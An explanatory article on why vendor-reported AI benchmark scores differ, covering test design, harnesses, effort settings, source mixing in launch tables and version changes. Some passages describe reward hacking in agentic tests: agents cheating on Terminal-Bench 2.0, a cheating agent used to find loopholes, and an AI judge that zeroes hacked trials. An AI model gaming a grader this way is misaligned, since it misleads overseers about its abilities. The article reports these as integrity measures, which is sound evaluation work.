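# How reliable are vendor-reported AI benchmark scores on agentic coding and reasoning tests?

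## How Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 produce a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use benchmarks to show what their large language models can do. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and operate other software. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of the model's benchmark scores beside those of rival models, and customers, journalists and policymakers use these scores to compare models.

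Many of the figures are vendor-reported scores, meaning that the company that makes the model ran the test itself. A verified score is one that the benchmark's maintainers ran or checked. The distinction matters because two testers can honestly get different percentages from the same model and tasks, depending on the choices they make when running the test.

Vendors' score tables often include Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2. Terminal-Bench tests agentic coding, in which a model works through many steps on a computer without help. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from academic subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles. A vendor can run and grade the first two on its own machines, but it depends on the maintainers of ARC-AGI-2 for the scores that count on that test.

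### From a task to a percentage

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 64.8%, give or take 3.1 points. The score appears in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Docker creates containers, closed-off computer environments that start out the same every time. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists a fourth part, a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. One task from an early version, which the testing company Vals AI reprints, is to train a fastText model, a small program that sorts texts into categories.

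A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to do this job. The harness (also called a scaffold or, on leaderboards, an agent) is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. It passes the instruction to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns their output. In the fastText task, the model might list the files, read a few lines of the training data, install the library and train a first classifier. If the accuracy is poor, it can change a setting, train again and save the better version.

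Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The choice of harness affects the result, so each score measures a model and its harness together. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a harness that the benchmark's makers built to work with any model. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in Terminus 2 (74.4%) than in Google's own Gemini CLI (66.3%).

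The tester also picks an effort setting, which controls how much the model may reason before it answers. Opus 5.5 ran at "max". Snorkel AI notes that this setting comes from the harness and is not a Terminal-Bench parameter, so "max" has no common meaning across companies. In its full run, Opus 5.5 used 8.0 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also at "max" but in OpenAI's Codex harness, used 1.5 billion.

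A grader is the program, answer key or judge that decides whether the model solved the task. In Terminal-Bench, it is the task's own test script, which examines what the agent left behind after finishing or running out of time. For a text classifier, the script can load the saved file and count how many unseen texts it labels correctly. Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, then records the result. According to *task difference*, a page of Harbor's documentation, each task has to produce its own reward, currently by writing it to a text file. Terminal-Bench gives no partial credit, so a classifier that just misses the required accuracy earns zero.

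A trial is one attempt by one model at one task. Models rarely act the same way twice, so testers repeat each task and average the results. The run command on the version 2.1 leaderboard sets five trials per task. If an agent passes the fastText task in three of them, that task contributes 0.6 to the total; it would contribute 1 if one success were enough. The average over all tasks is called pass@1, the share of tasks solved when every trial counts, not only the best.

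Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. With five trials of each, that makes 330 trials, and 214 successes would give the reported score of 64.8%. Snorkel AI says the margin of 3.1 points reflects variation from run to run, so it doesn't measure how much the score might change with 66 other tasks of the same kind.

### Terminal-Bench

Stanford University and the Laude Institute, which supports computer science research, led the first release of Terminal-Bench in May 2025. Its 80 tasks covered subjects including scientific workflows, network configuration, games, data analysis and security vulnerabilities. The maintainers have since replaced the task set twice and corrected it in between, so a score means little without its version number. "Coding" has also become a loose description of the tasks, since agents in version 3.0 submit files including database snapshots, formal proofs, musical scores and designs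 for mechanical parts.

At the launch of version 3.0, Terminal-Bench described several checks on new tasks. Reviewers try each task with a leading model, an "oracle" agent that carries out the reference solution, and an agent that tries to cheat. Experts in the field then compare the instruction with the test script, because the script can include requirements that are missing from the instruction. The cheating agent is meant to reveal opportunities for reward hacking, in which a model passes through a loophole without the skill being tested. To further guard against this, the test script now runs in a separate container that receives only the agent's finished files.

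Agents are deliberately given full internet access during the test, and because the tasks are public, they could find solutions online. The harness includes an instruction not to look for solutions or hints to the specific task, and the maintainers call this instruction "surprisingly effective".

Anyone may run Terminal-Bench. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) presents Harbor as a package that works with any agent developers can install in a container, and one command now starts the whole test. A vendor can therefore test its own model before release, using the harness and effort setting it prefers, and publish the result without asking permission.

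The maintainers' leaderboard at tbench.ai has stricter rules. For version 2.0, outside teams submitted results from their own runs. After the community found cases of cheating, Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* announced that submitters would have to provide a complete record of every passing trial. An AI judge would read these records, and any trial with reward hacking would score zero. For version 2.1, a member of the Terminal-Bench team ran the evaluations and verified the results. Terminal-Bench discloses that grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute supported the leaderboard runs for version 4.0. Most of these funders are vendors of the models being checked, but the maintainers keep the data behind their published results on Harbor's hub.

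Other organisations also publish Terminal-Bench scores, under different rules. Epoch AI copies results from the version 2.0 leaderboard but lists only the best harness for each model in its own ranking. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, specifies three trials per task on version 4.0 rather than five.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked next after Opus 5.5 in the October 2026 table, with 61.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol with 58.2% each. The table predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, which came out in November.

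### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older knowledge tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed the benchmark's 2,500 questions. A prize fund of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

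Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to try each question on several of the strongest models of the time, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that met this standard. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and in a second round the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. The 2,500 public questions are fewer than one in five of those that passed the model test, and some questions with wrong reference answers still passed review.

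The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that models could already answer, so those scores are a poor measure of how much the models knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8.0%. o3-mini, tested only on the text-only questions, scored 13.4%. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A rise from 3% to 60% is still a very large gain.

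About a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. Around 14% include an image. In one published sample, the model has to give the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone near the tail of hummingbirds. In the original set-up, a standard prompt instructs the model to write out its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence level between 0 and 100%. The grader, a language model (o3-mini), compares the final answer with the answer key and marks a wrong answer wrong, however sensible the reasoning. It can accept equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The confidence levels are used to calculate a separate measure, calibration error, which shows how far a model's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy. Calibration error was above 70% for every model in the first round.

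The questions and answers for Humanity's Last Exam are public, so anyone can run the exam, and vendors can grade their own models. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect models that are overfitted to the public ones. Scale AI runs the official leaderboard. Zoom set up the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* because, it says, the official one leaves out tool use.

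Vendors commonly publish two scores for Humanity's Last Exam, one without tools and one with them. The score without tools comes closest to the original exam. Testing with tools has no standard set-up, as entries in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* show. One lists web search, web page retrieval and code execution, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader and a limit of one million tokens. According to the entry for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the company did not specify the tools. Web access also brings a risk of contamination, in which test tasks or their answers reach a model through its training data or, during a test, through the web.

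The scores Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, are among the highest recent ones. Anthropic's figures in the table come from a reprint by Vellum, a company that makes AI development software, and DeepSeek's come from LLM Reference.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 points |
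| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points |

DeepSeek's model is 18 points behind Fable 5.1 without tools and 5 points behind with them. Both comparisons are correct, but a reader's impression of the gap will depend heavily on which one they see.

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the full Humanity's Last Exam in its index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a shorter, refined set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis asks a model each question once, without tools. Scores on HLE-Diamond and the full exam are not interchangeable.

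### ARC-AGI-2

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns a new skill. The puzzles therefore require no language or specialist knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each task has two or more demonstration pairs, usually about three, each with an input grid and an output grid. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, normally shown as colours. The test taker has to infer the rule from these pairs and draw the output grid for a new input.

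The following puzzle is invented and much easier than a real one, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
Demonstration 1     Demonstration 2     Test

2 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    0 0 0      5 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  0 0 0      0 4 0 →  0 0 0      0 0 6 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    2 0 0      0 0 0    0 4 0      0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

In the first demonstration, the grid might be turning upside down, or the coloured cell might be falling to the bottom. The second demonstration rules out turning, because that would have left the 4 in the middle. So the cells fall, and the correct answer has two empty rows above a row reading 5 0 6. The grader compares the answer with the solution cell by cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Test takers get two attempts at each test input, one more than pass@1 allows.

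ARC-AGI-2 came out in early 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format as its predecessor. Between two and ten members of the general public tried each task without training, and at least two of them solved it.

ARC-AGI-2 has public, semi-private and private sets of tasks. Anyone can use the public tasks, which include 400 training tasks from the first version of the benchmark, for practice and development. The semi-private set has 120 unpublished tasks, which the maintainers send to AI companies' servers during testing. The private set has another 120 tasks, which the maintainers reserve for their prize competition and a few trusted parties. In the 2025 competition, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on the private set.

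Scores for commercial models come from the semi-private set, which vendors cannot run themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, runs it under its ARC Prize Verified programme. Its testing policy requires companies to agree not to retain any data from the test. The foundation acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time, which is why it calls the set "semi-private". The model receives a task and returns a grid, with no harness and by default no tools. Web search stays off because it could expose the tasks. The foundation often repeats the test at several effort settings, but each score comes from a single run costing no more than $10,000.

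The ARC Prize Foundation publishes results on its website, arcprize.org. If it tested a model before release, it publishes the results within 30 days of the release. Outside developers can post their own results on a separate community leaderboard, but the foundation does not verify these by default. If it selects an ARC-AGI-2 entry for verification, it accepts the new score only when the public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other.

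ARC-AGI-2 scores have risen from near zero to near 100% in 18 months. *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported 3% for OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on November 17, 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. The test has 120 tasks, so each is worth about 0.8 percentage points. GPT-6 scored 95.0% in September, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over it is about one task in a single run.

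Differences that small are a sign of saturation, which happens when the best models all score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. The first generation, ARC-AGI-1, is already saturated. Nine entries from September to November 2026 have the same score, 98.5%.

ARC-AGI-2's successor, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. A model has to explore unfamiliar games, work out the goal and plan its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

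## Launch documents: how vendors assemble their comparison tables

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes only the higher of the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 99.9%. The table puts it beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, which ARC Prize tested in its standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions in a footnote that Astra ran in a different harness, but anyone who looks only at the table will see two scores that seem to come from the same test.

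Many launch tables are composites of this kind. Vendors usually release a new model with a launch post that contains the main table, a system card or model card that describes the model and its tests, and sometimes a separate note on methodology. Together, these documents often show who ran each test and how it was set up.

### Where the numbers come from

Google discloses its sources more fully than most vendors. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, states that scores for other companies' models are self-reported by those companies unless it names another source. It names other sources for many of the tests, so the origin of a score changes from row to row.

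| Test | Gemini's score | Rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Google's own run | Public leaderboard |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Google's own run | Rivals' self-reports |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize, verified | ARC Prize, verified |
| MRCR v2 (recall from long texts) | Google's own run | Google's own run |

One organisation tested every model on ARC-AGI-2 and MRCR v2, but each company tested its own models on Humanity's Last Exam, so the prompts, graders and effort settings could all differ.

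For Terminal-Bench, Google used only scores from the Terminus 2 harness. Using a single harness removes one difference between the models, but Terminus 2 lowered Claude Fable 5's score and raised Gemini 3 Pro's.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, a note from February 2026, gives the same rule on self-reports. Google ran rival models itself on a few tests, including the 2025 International Math Olympiad and Codeforces programming problems, because it could find neither self-reported nor official leaderboard scores for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar approach, in which the company generally takes other developers' figures from their published results or public leaderboards but ran some of the tests itself.

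### Four launches in one week

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the four sets of results and found that several numbers appeared unchanged in more than one announcement.

One of the shared tests was DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks. The vendors' scores for their own new models were 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. These scores came from more than one tester, so they may not rank the models reliably. Anthropic averaged five of its own trials. Meta ran its model with a harness called mini-swe-agent and copied its rivals' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, according to the developer site Tenten. Google took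 its rivals' scores from the same leaderboard.

The copying explains some small discrepancies. On DeepSWE, OpenAI's table lists 73.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists 74.0% and 73.0%. The leaderboard displayed whole numbers, so Meta probably copied the rounded scores and added a decimal place. Apart from rounding, the two tables agree for these models.

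OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a more mixed origin. Anthropic's system card contains both its own results and the public leaderboard's, which makes it possible to trace most of the row:

| Model | Anthropic's own run | Public leaderboard | OpenAI's table, September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | – | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
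| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 37.3% | 37.3% |

OpenAI gives no source for the scores in this row. Its score for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's run, its scores for Fable 5 and Sol match the leaderboard, and its score for Opus 5 matches neither. Marie recorded 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5 in the same row. Both are Anthropic's figures, so OpenAI may have replaced them soon after launch.

The mixture does little harm here. Anthropic averaged 15 trials per task for these three Claude models, compared with five on the leaderboard, and estimated a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. Its results are close to the leaderboard's, and the models rank in the same order in both. Anthropic's score for Fable 5 was lower than the leaderboard's. This is modest evidence that vendor-reported scores are reliable, at least where the vendor and the maintainers use the same harness.

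The choice of which Claude model to list had a larger effect. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and as Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved users. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, five points more than Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, so it leads only if the table lists Fable rather than Mythos. Listing Fable is reasonable, because most customers can buy only that one. For ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro, OpenAI put Mythos scores in the Fable columns and disclosed this in a footnote.

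For Humanity's Last Exam with tools, OpenAI reprinted Anthropic's scores for three Claude models beside 57.2% for Astra. Anthropic's system card describes the tools, token limit and grader it used, and Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. OpenAI's launch post gives no such description for Astra. The comparison puts OpenAI's own model about eight points behind Fable 5.1, but readers can't tell from the post whether the two were tested under the same conditions.

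### One model with several scores

The scores vendors reported for Claude Opus 5 differed more on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 tasks in which a model operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. One of the benchmark's two scoring rules gives partial credit for the steps a model completes, and the other counts a task only if every step is right.

| Publication | Partial credit | Every step right | Set-up |
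|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 70.6% | – | Earlier task files |
| Anthropic, September | 75.4% | 39.6% | August task files, with later fixes to tasks and grading |
| OpenAI, September | 70.2% | – | Offline tasks only, official settings |
| Meta, September | 68.3% | 31.4% | Not stated on the launch page |

The July figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic describes the figure as a first-attempt success rate, but its size suggests a partial-credit score. In September, Anthropic reran the model on the benchmark's new task files, with corrections to the tasks and grading scripts that it had reported to the benchmark's creators. Anthropic said the new scores replaced the July ones and were "not directly comparable" with results on earlier releases.

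Marie found in Google's methodology note that Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI avoided the revised version and used scores that the benchmark's creators had reproduced for Claude on the offline tasks. It said in a footnote that these scores came from the official settings, without Anthropic's changes.

Meta's table would look different with Anthropic's scores for Opus 5. With partial credit, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.9%, which is 1.4 points behind Opus 5 in Meta's table but 8.5 points behind Anthropic's September figure. Under the stricter rule, Muse Spark leads Opus 5 by 32.0% to 31.4% in Meta's table, but Anthropic reports 39.6% for Opus 5. Substituting Anthropic's figures wouldn't make the comparison fair, because Meta hasn't reported a score for Muse Spark on the revised test.

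The gap is larger still on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that span several applications, such as updating customer records and sending the right messages. Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's September system card and 50.3% in Meta's table, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% and 46.7%. Meta's model, Muse Spark, scored 49.6%, so a reader who compared that with Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 would wrongly conclude that Muse Spark was far ahead.

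Two features of the benchmark could explain such a gap. Zapier, the software company that created it, keeps some tasks private and publishes 600 others. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, official scores come from the private tasks, and a model passes a task only if it meets every requirement. Anthropic used these leaderboard scores. Shepard and Salimans (2026) say in *AutomationBench* that they made the private tasks harder than the public ones, so a run on the public tasks would probably produce higher scores.

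The scoring rule could matter even more. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a variant called AutomationBench-AA on Zapier's private tasks and counted the share of objectives that a model met without breaking any guardrails. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.5% under this rule. The same model scored 17.0% on Zapier's own leaderboard, which uses a stricter rule, according to Anthropic's July system card. Meta's figures for Opus 5 and Sol are in the range expected under the more lenient rule, but its launch page lists only the name "AutomationBench" and doesn't identify the task set or the scoring rule.

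Anthropic and Meta report nearly identical scores on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work that Artificial Analysis runs and scores for every model. Both list Opus 5 at 1,824 points, and they differ by one point on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can compare vendors' tables directly when the vendors copy their scores from the same independent tester.

### Fresh runs for new models, older numbers for rivals

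Marie objects to uneven comparisons, in which the new model may get a fresh test with the newest harness, a carefully chosen configuration and the highest effort setting, while its rivals appear with older, rounded or lower-effort results. He doesn't object to reusing published scores in itself. Google's rule for Gemini 3.5 Flash can allow such a mismatch, because Google DeepMind prefers rivals' scores at their maximum reasoning settings but uses the best result available where a rival hasn't published one.

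Set-ups were unequal on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition. It tests whether a model's changes to a program are good enough to merge without human editing, and it penalises changes outside the task, even helpful ones. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup, unnecessary complexity and excessive test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the test and that Astra receives a similar one in the company's Codex product.

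Anthropic had also tried adding an instruction. Fable 5.1 was losing points at high effort because it made small, unrequested edits, and Anthropic found that telling it to be brief reduced them. Anthropic reported the score without that instruction to keep to the official test. OpenAI's table then compared Astra's score with extra instructions, 64.5%, to Fable 5.1's score without them, 63.6%, which makes the 0.9-point lead hard to interpret. Even with the extra instructions, Astra scored slightly below the older Fable 5, which scored 64.9%.

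The two companies also choose the effort setting after seeing the results. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode comes from medium effort, where the model did best, although most scores in its system card come from maximum effort. This is a fair way to measure a model's best performance, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high because it partly reflects luck.

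Rerunning the benchmarks on every rival model would not necessarily be fairer, because a vendor knows the best prompts, tools and settings for its own model and has little incentive to find them for a competitor's. A rival's self-reported score, by contrast, reflects the rival's own effort to do well. Marie himself argues that quoting a public score can be better than testing a rival in an unfamiliar or poorly tuned set-up, if the vendor names the source and the test conditions are the same.

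Meta has tried to avoid understating rivals' scores when it reruns tests. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a policy of using whichever was better for each rival, its self-reported score or Meta's own reproduction. On coding and agentic tests, Meta used self-reported scores where they existed. For Muse Spark 1.3, Tenten reports that Meta chose the highest comparable score and cautioned that its settings for other companies' models were "best-effort". The policy favours rivals, but Meta still decides which scores are comparable. It listed Opus 5 at 68.3% on OSWorld 2.0, below both figures that Anthropic had published.

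When a vendor reruns its rivals' models, it may use a different grader than the rivals did. On HealthBench Professional, a set of doctors' conversations with AI models, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade the answers, while OpenAI retested the Claude models with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Both companies adjusted the scores for answer length.

| Model | Anthropic's result | OpenAI's result | Difference |
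|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% | −4.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% | −2.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% | −3.4 points |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%. It leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points in OpenAI's rerun, but would lead by only 0.1 points if OpenAI had copied Anthropic's score for Fable 5. The rerun makes the models easier to compare because one tester applied the same procedure to all of them. But all three rivals scored lower than in their own developers' tests, and the documents don't contain enough detail to tell whether the grader, the prompts or something else was responsible.

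Vendors sometimes also change the test. For BenchCAD, in which models write code for mechanical parts, Anthropic corrected a faulty prompt, accepted another valid form of answer and changed which block of code counted as the submission. It tested Claude on a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files. OpenAI reprinted Anthropic's scores beside its own and mentioned the three changes in a footnote, but not the smaller sample. Anthropic reprinted OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the full set. The smaller sample probably matters little, because Anthropic had previously found that results on it were within about one percentage point of those on the full set.

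### Choosing what to show

A vendor also decides which tests and which rivals appear in its main table. The text of Anthropic's system card includes results for four tests that are missing from the summary table: DeepSWE, FrontierCode, the public Legal Agent Benchmark and Toolathlon, a test of software tools. Fable 5.1 did worse on each of them than at least one older Claude model. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, for example, it completed 19.1% of the tasks, compared with 23.6% for Opus 5 in July.

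This looks like selection, but Anthropic also included several tests on which Fable 5.1 trails, such as ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.6 Sol leads it by 92.5% to 90.0%. It also left out some of Fable 5.1's best results, including first place on FrontierSWE v2 and a record score on CursorBench. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the omissions make Fable 5.1's improvement over its predecessors look more consistent.

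Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* emphasises DeepSWE, on which Gemini 3.8 Flash beats most larger competitors. The post's text doesn't mention Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the model scored 19.1%, far behind the leading models, but according to Marie, Google's comparison table included that score. By Vellum's count, Gemini 3.8 Flash won eight of the table's 14 rows. The post also reports 54.9% on HLE-Verified, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic and OpenAI reported scores on the original exam, so this result can't be compared directly with those of their new models.

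Leaving out a rival can affect a comparison as much as leaving out a test. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with either Fable model. Fable 5.1 scored 1,853 on GDPval-AA v2, against Muse Spark's 1,754. OpenAI's table left out all Meta models, so its DeepSWE row includes Astra's 74.1% but not the 75.4% Meta had reported for Muse Spark 1.3. Some of these gaps may exist only because the launches were so close together.

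A vendor can have a good reason to leave a cell empty. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on three life science tests because the models refused most of the questions. It also left Fable 5.1's cell blank on OSWorld 2.0, although Anthropic had published a score of 77.9%, compared with Astra's 72.6%. Anthropic's score came from the revised tasks, so listing the two together would have been misleading. Even so, the table omitted the strongest published challenge to OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's best computer use model".

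OpenAI did publish some unfavourable comparisons. Its table shows Astra behind all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam and on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

### Scores that change after publication

Vendors can change their published tables without notice. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a *Fortune* reporter compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch post and found five altered metrics. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Two Claude scores on HealthBench Professional also rose.

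OpenAI also changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a new set of cybersecurity tasks from 5.5% to 11.5%. It told *Fortune* that it was considering reversing the change, and TNW reports that the higher score reflects a reasoning level customers cannot buy. On September 5, OpenAI's page listed 5.5%, with a footnote attributing the low score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit. The model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The higher score would have made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller.

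According to TNW, OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run. That could explain the smaller changes, but the fall of nearly ten points for Fable 5.1 is harder to explain. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often move in the final hours before a launch because companies are still changing the model, harness and grading. He suggested that companies should state what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

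Anthropic (2026) added a dated list of corrections to its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In an entry from June 25, the company acknowledges that it had described a change to BenchCAD's grading that was not yet part of the runs behind its published scores. The correction did not change the scores.

Vendors' mistakes can also lower their own scores. While preparing the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic found that its harness had been cutting off PDFs longer than 100 pages in GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents. An outsider could not have found this error by reading the earlier table. Scores rose substantially after Anthropic fixed the bug, and it reran its older models to keep the comparison fair.

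Missing details make other errors harder to find. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who checked OpenAI's system card for a description of the test on which Astra's rate of false statements changed. They found "barely any details about the evaluation" and no count of the test items. Without that count, readers cannot estimate how much of the difference between 4.2% and 2% might be due to chance.

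Readers can rarely calculate the size of an error, even from detailed documents. Opus 5 gained 4.8 points on OSWorld 2.0 between July and September, but Anthropic had changed both the task files and the grading, so the effect of each is unknown. Meta's launch page doesn't identify the changes that apply to its score on the same test. Anthropic does cite one useful measurement for DRACO, a test of research reports, whose creators found that using a different AI judge could move scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the models in the same order. They could measure this because they had several judges grade the test, and a launch table doesn't include those separate results.

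## Release histories: scores from different versions of a test

GPT-6 Astra's official Terminal-Bench scores are 87.4% on version 2.1 and 58.2% on version 4.0, both from OpenAI's Codex harness. Both scores are correct, but readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion if they see one without its version number or next to a rival's score on the other version.

Version lag is the problem of comparing or quoting scores from outdated or mismatched versions of a test or model. Readers can measure its effect using change logs and archived leaderboards, because maintainers often run the same models on the old and new versions.

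### Terminal-Bench from 1.0 to 4.1

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, checked more carefully |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New task set covering more kinds of work |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, 19 repaired, new limits on time and computing power |

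The best scores have gone up and down with these releases. Terminal-Bench (2025) credited the May 2025 record on the first version, 43.2%, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A month later, the coding tool Warp reached 52%, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*. GPT-5.5 had passed 80% on version 2.1, but when version 3.0 came out in July 2026, the top score on it was 34.4%. A chart of top scores without version numbers would seem to show AI agents getting much worse that month.

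The first version of Terminal-Bench consisted of several sets of tasks. The plan at launch was to add more tasks every week. The project later listed the launch set, a patched copy of it and a pre-release set of 247 tasks side by side, so the name "Terminal-Bench" alone does not identify which test produced a score from 2025.

Some of the early tasks also stopped working as intended. Merrill and Shaw give the example of a task to download a YouTube video, where a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. This was one reason for version 2.0. The other was that models had improved, so the test needed harder tasks.

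Academic records can preserve an outdated version too. The paper *Terminal-Bench* presents version 2.0, with 89 tasks on which leading models scored below 65%. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists a paper of the same name, *Terminal-Bench* (2026), whose abstract presents "Terminal-Bench 1.5", with 74 tasks and scores below 50%. Version 3.0 also has 74 tasks, so it is easy to confuse with version 1.5.

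According to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release announcement, version 2.1 kept the 89 tasks but repaired 28 with faulty instructions, resources or external dependencies. Harbor counts 26 modified tasks.

For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers started again with new tasks from fields such as finance, engineering and mathematics. They described the release as an alpha that would keep changing, and recommended that model developers cite the exact version and refer to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for comparable scores.

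Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed the next month. It added no tasks to version 3.0 and removed two that all the latest models solved, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

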